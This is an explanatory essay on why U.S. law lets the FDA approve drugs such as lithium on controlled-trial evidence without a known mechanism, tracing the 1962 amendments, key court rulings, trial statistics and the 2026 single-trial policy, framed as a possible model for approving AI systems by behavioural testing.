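# Drug approval without a known mechanism, and whether it is a model for approving AI

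## What drug approval asks, and how the 1962 law came about

In the United States, a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it. The company must show from controlled studies in patients that the drug works, and it must show that the drug is safe enough for its intended use. It does not have to show how the drug works. Doctors have prescribed some medicines for decades without anyone being able to show how they work.

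Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder that the FDA first approved in 1970, is one of these. Like every prescription drug, it has a label, which in this field means the FDA-approved prescribing information, a long technical document for doctors. The current lithium label from RemedyRepack (2026), a firm that repackages medicines, has a section on the mechanism of action, the chain of biological events by which a drug produces its effect. That section is a single sentence ending in the word "unknown". Elsewhere the label describes in detail what happens to lithium in the body. The kidneys excrete it, the body does not metabolise it, and half of it is gone in roughly 18 to 36 hours. But the label does not explain how lithium in the blood leads to a steadier mood.

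The reason the law allows drugs to be approved without a known mechanism now matters outside medicine, because developers of advanced AI systems can also measure what a system does much better than they can explain how it does it. If a regulator can responsibly approve a medicine on its results, a regulator might be able to approve an AI system by testing its behaviour, without an explanation of its inner workings. Whether that follows depends on what the drug standard requires and why a good trial can be enough without an explanation of how the drug works.

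### What a trial measures

The lithium label also reports a trial in 81 children and adolescents who were in a manic or mixed episode and scored at least 20 on a standard scale of manic symptoms. Researchers gave lithium to 53 of them and a placebo to the other 28. After eight weeks, the average score had fallen by 12.9 points on lithium and 7.3 points on placebo. The estimated difference was 5.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5 to 10.5.

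The 7.3 points are the reason trials need such elaborate procedures. Patients who received no drug improved more than half as much as patients who did. Episodes of illness subside by themselves, people expect treatment to help, and they tend to seek it when they are at their worst. A doctor who had given lithium to all 81 patients would have seen a large improvement but could not have told how much of it the lithium had caused. The patients on placebo are the control group, and their scores estimate what would have happened without the drug.

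A control group helps only if it resembles the treated group. Trials make the groups similar through randomisation, in which chance decides who receives the drug. Without it, physicians tend to pick their healthier patients for an experimental treatment and leave the sicker ones in the control group, according to *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, a short history by Junod, an FDA historian. In a double-blind trial, neither the patients nor the researchers know who is taking what, so their hopes cannot bias the scores in the drug's favour. The endpoint is the outcome that the researchers compare, here the change in the mania score, and it is good practice to fix it before the trial begins.

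This procedure involves no theory of how lithium works. If the two groups differed only in what their capsules contained, and their results differed by more than chance would readily explain, then the contents of the capsules made the difference. The label also reports a second comparison, which tested the effect of withdrawing lithium. Of 31 young patients who were stable on lithium, 17 stayed on it and 14 switched to placebo. Over 28 weeks, 7 of the 17 dropped out, compared with 11 of the 14. These numbers are small, but the inference again requires no account of the biology.

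William Beaver, the pharmacologist whom Junod credits with drafting the FDA's first rules on controlled studies, wrote in a court affidavit that discoveries come from the animal laboratory, chance observation or a perceptive clinician at the bedside. The controlled trial, he wrote, exists to separate the few real discoveries from "a legion of false leads". On this view, it does not much matter where an idea for a drug came from or whether the theory behind it was right.

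### The route to approval

Trials come in a fixed order. The company first studies the drug in the laboratory and in animals, then files an investigational new drug application. It may begin testing in people if the FDA does not object within 30 days. The patient numbers below come from Junod and are typical, not legal limits.

| Stage | Usual size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Phase I | 20 to 80 people | Side effects and dose |
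| Phase II | Up to a few hundred patients | First controlled test of whether the drug works |
| Phase III | Several hundred to several thousand patients | Enough evidence to weigh benefit against risk and to write the label |
| Phase IV | Varies | Further study after the drug is on sale |

After Phase III the company sends the FDA a new drug application with the trial results, the proposed label and a description of the manufacturing process. The Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness* lists three questions that FDA reviewers must answer. Is the drug safe and effective in its proposed use, with benefits that outweigh its risks? Is the proposed label appropriate? Are the manufacturing methods good enough to keep the product's identity, strength and purity constant? The application must also describe the drug's effects on the body,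 so reviewers see whatever the company knows about mechanism, but none of the three questions depends on knowing the mechanism.

Whether a drug works, whether it is safe enough and how it works are separate questions, though people often confuse them. Trials have shown that lithium works, but nobody knows how. Whether it is safe enough is a much closer call. Its label opens with a boxed warning that poisoning can occur at doses close to the useful ones. Under the label, doctors should not start treatment unless they can get prompt and accurate blood tests. These tests make the drug usable despite the narrow margin, because doctors can keep the concentration within a range that experience has shown to be tolerable without knowing what lithium does in the brain.

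### From the 1906 Act to the 60-day rule

Congress built this system piecemeal, in response to disasters and scandals. The first federal statute, the Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906, required no testing. It banned adulterated drugs (those that fell short of their stated strength or purity) and misbranded ones (those with false labels). In 1911 the Supreme Court narrowed the ban on misbranding in a case about a product called Dr. Johnson's Cure for Cancer. The Court held that the Act covered false statements about what a drug was, but not about what it could cure. Congress responded in 1912 with the Sherley Amendment, which prohibited false claims of cure, but only where the government could prove intent to defraud.

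The Banbar case showed in the 1930s how little this achieved. Banbar was sold as a cure for diabetes, and its ingredients included milk sugar and horsetail, a plant. Insulin was available by then, but diabetics were giving it up for Banbar. According to Junod, the FDA seized the product, and the proprietor defended himself with letters from grateful customers. Government officials matched some of the letters to the death certificates of their writers, who had all died of diabetes. The proprietor still won, because the letters made it plausible that he believed in his product. The case illustrates why testimonials are worthless as evidence. It also shows that an ineffective drug can kill even if it isn't poisonous, when patients take it instead of one that works.

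In 1937 a company dissolved sulfanilamide, an early drug against bacterial infections, in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical relative of antifreeze, and sold the mixture as Elixir Sulfanilamide. John Swann, another FDA historian, says in the FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962* that the company had checked only the taste and colour, which was legal. The mixture killed 107 people, according to Lehnhard (1973), in *A Legislative History of the Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act*. The FDA could remove the product only on a technicality, because the word "elixir" implied alcohol and the product contained none.

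The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 followed within a year. For the first time, a company had to submit evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the company could start selling by default if the FDA did not object within 60 days of the application, a period the agency could extend to 180 days.

The 1938 Act did not require proof that a drug worked, but the FDA considered effectiveness when judging the safety of drugs for grave diseases. George Larrick, the FDA commissioner, later told a congressional committee that many drugs were so dangerous that only a life-saving or similarly large benefit could justify them. The FDA used this reasoning to keep a number of worthless cancer and diabetes products off the market. When a drug was for a minor complaint and had no obvious dangers, however, the burden of proof on effectiveness lay with the government, as Lehnhard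 explains.

### Kefauver's hearings

Better methods already existed. In 1948 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill and his colleagues published a randomised trial of streptomycin against tuberculosis. Post-war Britain could not afford enough of the drug for everyone, and the shortage justified assigning it at random. But most drug companies had no reason to run such trials. One expert estimated in 1951 that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel for many years, recalled that the evidence in a company's application was usually a bundle of letters in which doctors who had received free samples wrote things like "I tried it out on eight patients and they all got along fine."

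Estes Kefauver, a Democratic senator from Tennessee who chaired the Senate's subcommittee on antitrust and monopoly, began hearings on drug prices in 1959. His staff had found very large mark-ups, beginning with antibiotics. The industry defended its profits by pointing to the cost of research and the many products that fail. This defense backfired because it gave the senators a reason to examine the research. A former medical director of the drug company Squibb agreed that failure is the essence of research, but testified that the trouble was that companies "market so many of their failures". Louis Lasagna, a leading clinical pharmacologist, told the senators that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were almost impossible to find.

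So an inquiry into prices became in part an inquiry into whether drugs worked. The bill Kefauver introduced in 1961 would have put downward pressure on prices and given the FDA more control over drug testing, partly as a remedy for ineffective drugs. The industry, the American Medical Association and many medical researchers opposed it, and the Kennedy White House did not support it at first. By early 1962 the bill had stalled.

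### How thalidomide carried the bill

Thalidomide was a sedative from the German company Chemie Grünenthal, and doctors in dozens of countries also prescribed it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company of Cincinnati applied to sell it in the United States under the name Kevadon. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency about a month earlier.

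Kelsey thought the evidence was closer to testimonial than to clinical science, and she wanted data on long-term toxicity, which the application lacked. She sent it back as incomplete within the 60 days. If she had let the period lapse, the company could have started selling the drug. Early in 1961 she learned from a British medical journal that some patients on thalidomide had developed peripheral neuritis, a painful nerve condition. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, drawing on her own wartime research into how drugs cross the placenta. Merrell complained to her superiors, who backed her. Late in 1961 a paediatrician in Germany and a gynaecologist in Australia independently traced clusters of severe limb defects in newborns to thalidomide. Swann puts the worldwide total at 8,000 to 10,000 cases, plus an unknown number of stillbirths.

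American newspapers paid little attention until Kefauver's staff gave the story to the *Washington Post*, which ran it on the front page in July 1962. It then emerged that Merrell had already supplied the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an "investigational" product. The doctors had given it to between 15,000 and 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant, and many of the patients did not know it was experimental. About 17 American babies had the characteristic defects, about 10 because of this distribution and the rest because their parents had brought the drug in from abroad.

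Kefauver's bill became law within three months. Voteview's *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226* records that the House of Representatives approved the final text by 347 votes to 0 on 4 October 1962. The Senate was also unanimous, and President Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October. Time's *Medicine* (1962) credited national shock over thalidomide rather than the senator's three years of investigation.

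Thalidomide was a safety disaster, but the main new requirement in the 1962 law was proof of effectiveness. The review *Thalidomide-induced teratogenesis* reports that the drug worked very well as a sedative and against nausea, so it would probably have passed a test of effectiveness. A stubborn reviewer had already used the safety rule in the 1938 Act to keep it off the American market. *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) likewise observes that effectiveness was not at issue in the thalidomide case, and that the response went far beyond the episode that provoked it.

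Legislative timing explains much of this. Kefauver had a bill ready when the scandal broke, and its provisions on testing came from his hearings, not from thalidomide. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of policy on drugs for rare diseases, recounts how Congress removed most of the measures on prices. Congress also added provisions to prevent a second thalidomide, some of which the FDA drafted. Companies now had to report animal tests before trying a drug on people, investigators had to obtain their subjects' informed consent, and the 60-day default ended, so a drug could reach the market only after the FDA had explicitly approved it. Congress kept the requirement to prove effectiveness, through what the statute calls adequate and well-controlled investigations.

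But the combination was only partly an accident. Kelsey disliked the Kevadon file's use of loose reports from friendly doctors in place of proper studies, and Lasagna and Goodrich disliked the same practice in the rest of the industry. The FDA had also been arguing since 1938 that nobody can call a drug's risk acceptable without knowing the drug's benefit. Both the hearings and the thalidomide affair were ultimately about bad evidence of what drugs did to patients. Congress was not trying to address drugs that had good evidence but no explanation of how they worked, and the new law left them alone.

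## The legal test: substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations

The U.S. *Drug Amendments of 1962* (1962) required the FDA to refuse any new drug that lacked "substantial evidence" of effectiveness. Substantial evidence means adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could fairly and responsibly conclude that the drug will have its claimed effect when doctors use it as the label directs. This definition is still in force, with one addition from 1997, and drug companies have gone to court over several of its phrases.

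### The definition, phrase by phrase

The evidence has to consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". An adequate and well-controlled investigation is a study whose design separates the drug's effect from chance, bias, placebo response and the natural course of the disease. "Clinical" means that the study is in patients. Testimonials like the Banbar letters fail this test, and so do the notes that doctors used to send back about free samples. Good biology without a trial fails it too. If a company can explain exactly what its drug does to a cell but has never run a controlled study in patients, it has no substantial evidence. (The FDA later made an exception, the Animal Rule, for drugs that nobody could ethically test for effectiveness in people.)

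Investigators must be "experts qualified by scientific training and experience" to evaluate whether the drug works. A drug's sales and its popularity with patients or busy practitioners therefore do not prove that it works.

Those experts must be able to conclude "fairly and responsibly" from the studies that the drug works. The verb in the statute is "could", so the experts need not be unanimous. Junod reports that a former FDA chief counsel placed the standard somewhere between a scintilla of evidence and a preponderance, which is low for American law. But the conclusion has to follow from the data, so a company can run a sound trial and still fail if it claims more than the trial supports.

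The company has to prove that the drug will have "the effect it purports or is represented to have". It chooses the claim and has to prove only that claim, not that its drug is better than those already on sale. The claim is about what happens to the patient, so the company can prove it fully without knowing anything about how the drug produces the effect.

The last phrase means that the proof must apply to the conditions of use in the label, which in practice means a particular illness, dose and kind of patient. A company cannot sell lithium for migraine on the evidence that it helps in mania.

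### The six grounds for refusing a drug

The same section of the statute lists the grounds on which the FDA must turn an application down:

1. The company has not tested the drug's safety by all reasonably applicable methods.
2. The tests show that the drug is unsafe, or do not show that it is safe.
3. The manufacturing methods are too poor to preserve the drug's identity, strength, quality and purity.
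4. The FDA has too little information to tell whether the drug is safe.
5. There is no substantial evidence that the drug has its claimed effect.
6. The label is false or misleading.

Ignorance of the mechanism of action is not one of the six grounds for refusal, and the FDA must approve the drug if it finds that none of the six applies. A reviewer cannot refuse an application just because the company's theory of how the drug works seems far-fetched or because the company has no theory.

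Mechanism can still matter indirectly. A label that stated an invented mechanism would be misleading, and reviewers may need to know something about a drug's biology before they can judge its safety. In those cases, the FDA would have to give the label or the safety question as its reason for acting.

### How Congress settled the wording

The idea of an effectiveness requirement had more than one source. Theodore Ellenbogen, the government lawyer who drafted the health department's drug bills, recalled in an interview now in the National Library of Medicine, *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), that his department had been planning new drug legislation well before Kefauver introduced his bill. He also recalled that Kefauver took up the effectiveness requirement after witnesses at his hearings had raised it.

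The Senate's July 1962 version of the drug bill used "substantial evidence" without defining it. President Kennedy objected that an undefined standard was inadequate. He wanted the FDA to be able to withdraw a drug whenever there was "a substantial doubt" about its safety or effectiveness. With thalidomide now in the news, the Senate Judiciary Committee met again and added a definition. It explained its choice in the second part of its report, *Drug Industry Act of 1962*, dated 21 August. Judge Latchum (1970) later quoted that explanation at length in *Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*.

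The committee had compared the "substantial evidence" test with a "preponderant evidence" test, under which the FDA would have accepted a claim only if most qualified experts thought the evidence supported it. It rejected the preponderant evidence test because it expected responsible experts to disagree about new drugs often, perhaps usually, and did not want disagreement to block a useful medicine. Under the substantial evidence test, a minority view could prevail if it rested on proper studies. The committee listed four reasons for rejecting a claim, all concerning the quality of the studies or the reasoning from them: the investigations might be inadequate, the investigations might be poorly controlled, the investigators might be unqualified, or the conclusions might not follow from the results.

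Congress specified the kind of evidence required and left people who could tell a good study from a bad one to evaluate it. Its reasons are in the testimony. Charles May, a professor of paediatrics, told Kefauver's subcommittee that it was a fallacy to expect truth from "a collection of impressions", and pointed out that doctors had had unbounded faith in leeches for hundreds of years. Louis Goodman, who co-wrote a leading pharmacology textbook, said that the individual practising doctor "cannot be the judge". Harry Dowling, who headed a university department of medicine, explained placebo effects and double-blinding. Judge Sloviter (1986), in *Warner-Lambert Company v. Heckler*, quotes a practical argument from Kefauver and four colleagues. They said that companies were introducing about 400 new drugs a year, and that no doctor could follow the evidence on them through hundreds of journals.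 In the meantime, they argued, an ineffective drug would usually be replacing an older one that worked.

The industry went along with this. Eugene Beesley, the president of Eli Lilly and chairman of the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, testified that companies should have to submit substantial evidence that a drug "produces the results claimed". Junod's account suggests that the companies did not understand what they were agreeing to when they accepted the phrase "adequate and well-controlled investigations" in a last-minute compromise. The health department's counsel saw at once what the wording meant, and remarked that it "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'".

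The testimony and committee reports that the courts later quoted contain no proposal that companies also be required to explain how their drugs worked, and no argument against one. The House and Senate texts on safety and effectiveness were identical with one minor exception, according to the 1970 ruling in *Upjohn v. Finch*, published by Justia.

Requiring an explanation of how a drug works would not have kept out the untested drugs that the witnesses complained of. Even the leeches would have passed, because they were used on the theory that illness came from an imbalance of the body's fluids.

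### The review of older drugs

The new standard also covered drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938. About 4,000 of these were still on sale, and the law gave their makers two years to find evidence that they worked. The FDA was fully occupied with new applications, so in 1966 it contracted with the National Academy of Sciences–National Research Council, an independent scientific body, to carry out the Drug Efficacy Study.

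Thirty panels, each with six specialists in one field of drug treatment, spent two years reviewing the products of 237 firms. They relied on the FDA's files, the companies' submissions, the published literature and their own expertise, and ran no trials themselves. They rated each claim separately as effective, probably effective, possibly effective, ineffective, or "effective but", which meant effective with a reservation. A sixth category was for mixtures of drugs where there was no good reason to think that every ingredient helped.

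The U.S. Supreme Court later reported that the panels had reviewed about 16,500 claims and found that 70% lacked substantial evidence. They found only 434 of the 4,000 drugs, about one in nine, effective for everything their makers claimed. Yet Latchum reports that the panels rated only about 7% of the drugs as ineffective. These figures are compatible because a drug with five claims could be effective for two of them, and because a claim rated "possibly effective" had failed the legal test even though no one had shown it to be false.

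Companies could then submit better evidence on the doubtful cases. By 1984 the FDA had judged 2,225 products effective and 1,051 not effective, about a third of those with a final decision. Another 167 were still pending.

The study is strong evidence that doctors' freedom to choose had not cleared unproven claims from the market, even after years of use. It is weaker evidence of how many of the drugs were useless, because the panels were judging old files from a time when the law did not require better studies. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most of the old studies were "inadequate beyond belief". Studies that poor do little to distinguish effective drugs from ineffective ones.

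### The 1970 rules

The FDA had difficulty getting the failed drugs off the market. Congress had not defined what made a study adequate or well controlled, and companies could demand a hearing before they lost an approval. When the FDA tried to remove Panalba, a combination drug made by Upjohn, a court blocked it. Full hearings for every doubtful product would have taken the agency years.

The FDA responded by specifying what evidence it would accept and refusing a hearing to any company that could not point to at least some evidence of that kind. It issued the first version of these rules in September 1969 without asking for comments, and Latchum struck that version down in January 1970 for that reason. The FDA then published a proposal, took comments and issued final rules on 8 May 1970.

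Under these rules, a study needed a clear objective, suitable patients, fair assignment to groups, a described method of observation and analysis, and a comparison with a control. The control could be a placebo, no treatment, an established treatment or, in some circumstances, the known course of the disease in earlier patients. Uncontrolled studies could only support controlled ones, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports. A company could apply for a waiver of any criterion that did not fit its study.

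The rules required companies to know precisely what was in a drug, though not how it worked. They had to standardise its identity, strength, quality, purity and dosage form, because otherwise the results would not apply to the product on sale.

### Doctors' impressions in court

The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association sued again. It accepted that the criteria were sound science for new drugs, but it wanted a lower standard for drugs already on the market. It also argued that Congress had chosen the word "substantial" to protect any drug "believed by a substantial number of experts" to work, even if most experts disagreed.

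This reading had some basis, since the Senate committee wanted to protect minority opinion. But the committee meant opinion based on controlled studies, and the association wanted the same protection for opinion without them. Latchum rejected the argument and upheld the rules. He called the criteria minimal requirements for any valid objective study, and noted that an investigator could meet them all and still produce a worthless result by choosing the wrong patients or the wrong analysis.

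The case that reached the Supreme Court concerned Lutrexin, which Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. When the company first applied in the 1950s, the FDA told it that its studies were not well enough controlled to justify the claims, but had to allow the drug's sale because it was safe. For the later review, the company sent a list of published articles, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It then added more material, but the FDA decided that none of the evidence met the 1970 rules and withdrew approval without a hearing.

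The company won on appeal. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson*, Judge Russell (1972) held that "substantial" was a mild word, meaning the support of "a responsible body of qualified opinion". He pointed out that no qualified expert had called Lutrexin ineffective, and that the former head of the FDA's Bureau of Medicine had described the company's studies as well controlled. He thought the gaps the FDA had found in the studies were a reason to hold a hearing and question the investigators.

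In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled partly for each side. A majority agreed that Hynson had submitted enough to deserve its hearing. But the Court sided with the FDA on the larger question, finding that the 1970 rules expressed well-established scientific principles and that Congress had been right to worry that "impressions or beliefs of physicians, no matter how fervently held, are treacherous".

The law exempts a drug from the approval process once experts generally recognise it as safe and effective, and Hynson wanted to prove that recognition with doctors' testimony. The Court held that general recognition also requires substantial evidence. Otherwise a company could have used anecdotes to avoid the rule that excluded them. The FDA withdrew Lutrexin's approval in 1976.

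### How large an effect, and how many trials

The statute does not specify how well a drug has to work. That question came up in *Warner-Lambert*, a dispute over enzyme tablets that several companies sold to reduce swelling and inflammation after injuries, surgery and childbirth. The companies submitted 31 studies, and the FDA rejected all of them. In 16, the investigators had let patients take other treatments, such as painkillers, without recording the details, so nobody could tell what the enzymes had contributed.

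A statistically significant difference can be due to chance or too small to matter, but some of the companies argued that it was enough, and that doctors could decide for themselves whether it was worth having. One study of their drug Chymoral made 240 comparisons of swelling, redness, bruising and pain among women who had had a surgical cut during childbirth. Six came out in Chymoral's favour, all on pain and all in subgroups that the FDA considered arbitrary, such as pain when sitting on day four among women whose labour had lasted more than eight hours. At the usual 5% threshold, 240 comparisons on a useless drug would yield about 12 significant differences by chance, about half of them in the drug's favour. Another study, of patients after hand surgery, found a statistically significant difference in swelling, but it was at most about a quarter of an inch. The FDA, relying on expert testimony,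 dismissed it as "therapeutically trivial".

Sloviter upheld the FDA, holding that a drug has to do patients some good, though a modest benefit is enough. She also rejected the companies' claim that the definition's reference to experts made their experts' conclusions binding. Experts carry out and interpret the studies, but the FDA decides whether the evidence meets the test. The companies suspected that the agency had decided beforehand that the enzymes could not work. Sloviter found no sign of this, and observed that 31 rejections were just as consistent with the enzymes not working. The FDA had given at least two methodological reasons for rejecting each study.

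Squibb claimed that its antibiotic product Mysteclin suppressed candida, a yeast, in the gut, according to the court's opinion on Justia. The FDA commissioner ruled that Squibb had not shown this suppression to be medically significant in itself, because an overgrowth of the yeast is not a disease. A company can therefore identify a real biological effect and still fail the test if it cannot show that the effect matters to patients.

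Because the definition uses the plural "investigations", the FDA took it to require at least two. Congress relaxed this requirement in the Food and Drug Administration Modernization Act of 1997. The FDA may now accept one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence, meaning further data used in place of a second investigation, if it judges that together they establish effectiveness. Congress did not define confirmatory evidence, and data on a drug's mechanism can qualify. Such data may therefore sometimes replace a second trial, but they cannot replace both trials, and a company with two good trials does not need to know the mechanism.

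### Peltzman's objection

In 1973, the year of the Hynson decision, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the 1962 law had done patients more harm than good. He used data from before the law to estimate how the number of drugs with new active ingredients depended on the size of the prescription market, then projected that relationship forward. The actual number fell to less than half of his projection.

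He then looked for an improvement in quality that might make up for the loss. He reasoned that if companies had been selling many useless drugs before 1962, doctors would have tried them and stopped prescribing them, so sales of new drugs should have held up better after the law than before it. He found little difference. He estimated that the net cost to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

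Critics replied that drug innovation had slowed in other countries too, perhaps because the easier discoveries had already been made and because thalidomide had made companies everywhere more cautious. In 1978 the economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain and found that research productivity had fallen in both, but considerably further in the United States. This suggests that regulation was partly to blame, but less than Peltzman's projection implied. Defenders of the law also objected that counting new drugs gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough.

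His measure of quality is the weakest part of the argument. It relies on doctors learning from experience which drugs fail, which is hard when patients on placebo improve too, as they did in the lithium trial. The Drug Efficacy Study found thousands of unsupported claims for drugs that doctors had been prescribing for years, so steady sales are poor evidence that those drugs worked.

Peltzman's point about delay is stronger. Patients go without a good drug while it is being tested and reviewed, and a duty to explain the mechanism would have lengthened the wait, which for lithium would still not be over. The FDA's *New Drug and Antibiotic Regulations* (1985), which rewrote the agency's approval procedures, estimated that approving 15 important drugs a year two months sooner would lead to about 500,000 additional prescriptions in the first year and would probably benefit more than 200,000 people.

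## Trial design, error rates and the effect of an unknown mechanism

The FDA's 1970 rules remain in force, in revised form, as section 314.126 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations. That section, the FDA's *Adequate and well-controlled studies* (2010), lists seven characteristics of such studies. Each addresses a different way an ineffective drug could appear to work.

| What the study must have | Rival explanation for a good result |
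|---|---|
| Objectives and methods of analysis set out in the protocol, the written plan of the study | The investigators searched the results for something favourable and then called it their question |
| A valid comparison with a control | The patients would have improved anyway, or the act of treating them helped |
| Patients who have the disease in question | Some of the patients who did well were never ill with it |
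| Fair assignment to groups, ordinarily by randomisation | The drug group was younger or less ill at the start |
| Measures against bias, such as blinding | Patients, observers or analysts saw what they hoped to see |
| Well-defined and reliable measures of response | The measure was so loose that raters could find improvement where there was none |
| An adequate analysis of the results | The groups differed in some other way, the investigators stopped at a lucky moment, or the difference was due to chance |

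The control need not be a placebo. It can be a different dose of the same drug, for example, or no treatment at all. Some alternatives control for less than a placebo does. Patients who receive no treatment know it, so the FDA accepts an untreated group only where the outcome is objective and the placebo effect is negligible.

Comparing a new drug with an established treatment is often the only ethical choice, because a placebo would leave sick people untreated. If the new drug does better, that is strong evidence that it works, but if the two do equally well, both may have worked or neither may have. The company then has to argue, usually from earlier placebo-controlled trials, that the old drug worked in this trial too.

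Earlier patients can serve as the control when a disease has a high and predictable death rate, as some cancers do, or when the effect of the drug is obvious, as it is with a general anaesthetic.

### Establishing a cause without explaining it

Once a study has ruled out the rival explanations in the table, as the lithium trial did, only the drug or chance can explain the result. That conclusion does not depend on any theory of how the drug works.

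A trial does use some biological knowledge, mostly about the disease. Investigators have to be able to diagnose it and choose an outcome that matters to patients. If they use earlier patients as the control, they also need to know the usual course of the disease without treatment.

A trial measures only the average effect of a certain dose, over a certain period, in the kind of patients who took part. Knowledge of the drug's biology can help extend that result beyond those conditions. For instance, the FDA sometimes accepts trials in adults as evidence that a drug works in children if other data show that the disease, the drug's pharmacology and the response to treatment are similar in both. A company that knows little about its drug's biology has less evidence for such an argument and may have to run another trial.

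### The 0.025 threshold

Even with honest randomisation and perfect blinding, the drug group may by chance contain more of the patients who were going to recover anyway. Statisticians therefore calculate a p-value, the probability that a useless drug would have produced a result at least as favourable as the one in the trial. The trial counts as a success if the p-value falls below a threshold that the investigators fixed beforehand.

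The common threshold is a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which covers only chance results that favour the drug. It is equivalent to the more familiar two-sided threshold of 0.05, which is split equally between chance results that favour the drug and those that favour the control. The lithium trial in children and adolescents narrowly met this threshold, with a confidence interval that corresponds to a one-sided p-value of a little under 0.02.

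A threshold of 0.025 gives a false-positive rate of 0.025, so one useless drug in 40 will succeed in a single trial. If a drug has to succeed in two independent trials, the probability that a useless one succeeds in both is 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or one in 1,600.

This multiplication is valid only if the two trials do not share a flaw. Luck in assigning patients is independent from one trial to the next. But if side effects reveal which patients are on the drug, and both trials use an outcome that hope can influence, both can go wrong in the same direction. The FDA's earlier draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2019), advised that two trials of different design may for this reason be more persuasive than exact copies. It added that a second trial also protects against fraud and results peculiar to one site, which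 a smaller p-value in a single trial does not.

The figure also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it ran four trials of a useless drug and could present the best two, the chance that both succeeded would be about 0.0036, nearly six times as high. So FDA reviewers consider all the relevant trials, and a sound trial that rules out any meaningful benefit can cast doubt on the successful ones.

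Requiring a second trial makes a working drug more likely to fail. The power of a trial is the probability that it will succeed if the drug works, and companies often aim for about 90%. A working drug that has to pass two trials with 90% power will pass both 81% of the time.

### One trial as the default

In February 2026 the FDA announced that it would no longer routinely ask for two pivotal trials, meaning trials that it treats as a main basis for approval. The announcement came from Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's centre for vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary, then the FDA commissioner. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) explained that the new default would be one adequate and well-controlled investigation plus confirmatory evidence, a combination the law has allowed since 1997.

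They accepted that a second trial cuts the risk of a false positive from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000, but thought this protection mattered most when companies tested substances with little biological promise. Companies now work out what a drug acts on and measure its intermediate effects, so reviewers can check whether all the biological evidence is consistent. Their example was imatinib, a leukaemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. The science behind it was so sound, and its effect so large, that a fall in deaths later appeared in national cancer statistics. They added that a pivotal trial may cost between $30 million and $150 million and take years.

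Imatinib shows that a well-understood drug can justify early confidence, but it is a famous success and so is weak evidence of how often such confidence is right. Prasad and Makary also argued that two trials give no protection if both have a poor control group or a dubious endpoint. That is true, but one poor trial is no better, so the point supports better trials rather than fewer. They replied that reviewers could examine a single trial more closely. *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard* (2026), from the law firm Troutman, called the idea that the change might increase scrutiny "speculative at best".

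One exception to the new default concerns mechanism. Prasad and Makary wrote that the FDA may still require more trials if a treatment has a "nebulous, pluripotent, or nonspecific mechanism of action". This follows from their own reasoning, because if biological understanding makes the second trial unnecessary, the case for skipping it is weaker when nobody understands how the drug works.

Former officials objected more to how the FDA made the change than to the change itself. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), Peter Pitts, a former FDA associate commissioner, said that a two-page opinion piece was no substitute for a detailed explanation and asked whether its authors had consulted anyone. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the criteria reasonable but wanted more clarification. Richard Pazdur, who had briefly headed the FDA's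 drug centre, had told the *Wall Street Journal* that the change and how the agency announced it were among his reasons for leaving.

The FDA gave the details in June in a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), which describes two main ways to succeed with a single trial. One is to add strong confirmatory evidence, which would generally come from trials of the same drug in a related disease or of similar drugs. The other is to run a "highly persuasive" trial, which can be supported by weaker evidence from early-phase studies. Such a trial would typically have a broad range of patients, an important endpoint such as death or irreversible harm, consistent results on other outcomes and very little missing data.

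A company whose drug has an unknown mechanism will often find it hard to supply the strong confirmatory evidence, because the FDA looks partly at mechanism of action when it decides whether another disease or drug is similar enough to count. Such a company is therefore more likely to need a highly persuasive trial. The FDA says in the draft that the right significance threshold depends on the prior probability, meaning how likely the drug seemed to work before the trial began. Its example of a low prior probability is a case in which "the disease pathophysiology and drug mechanism are not well understood". It says that a single trial at the usual 0.025 threshold may not limit false positives enough in such a case.

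The draft does not specify what threshold would be enough. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that companies ask the FDA for examples. Under the draft, the FDA may also accept a looser threshold, above 0.025, for a rare or deadly disease with no good treatment, because rejecting a useful drug would do more harm in such cases and large trials may be impossible.

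The guidance is not yet final. Public comments closed on 22 September 2026, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* still described it as a draft on 3 December. Even a final version would not bind the FDA or companies. The legal test of substantial evidence has not changed. The European Medicines Agency has accepted single-trial applications since 2001, but on stricter terms. The trial must be "exceptionally compelling", with statistical evidence "considerably stronger than p<0.05". In September 2026 the European agency's leaders argued against making one trial a rigid default.

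### How the prior probability changes the result

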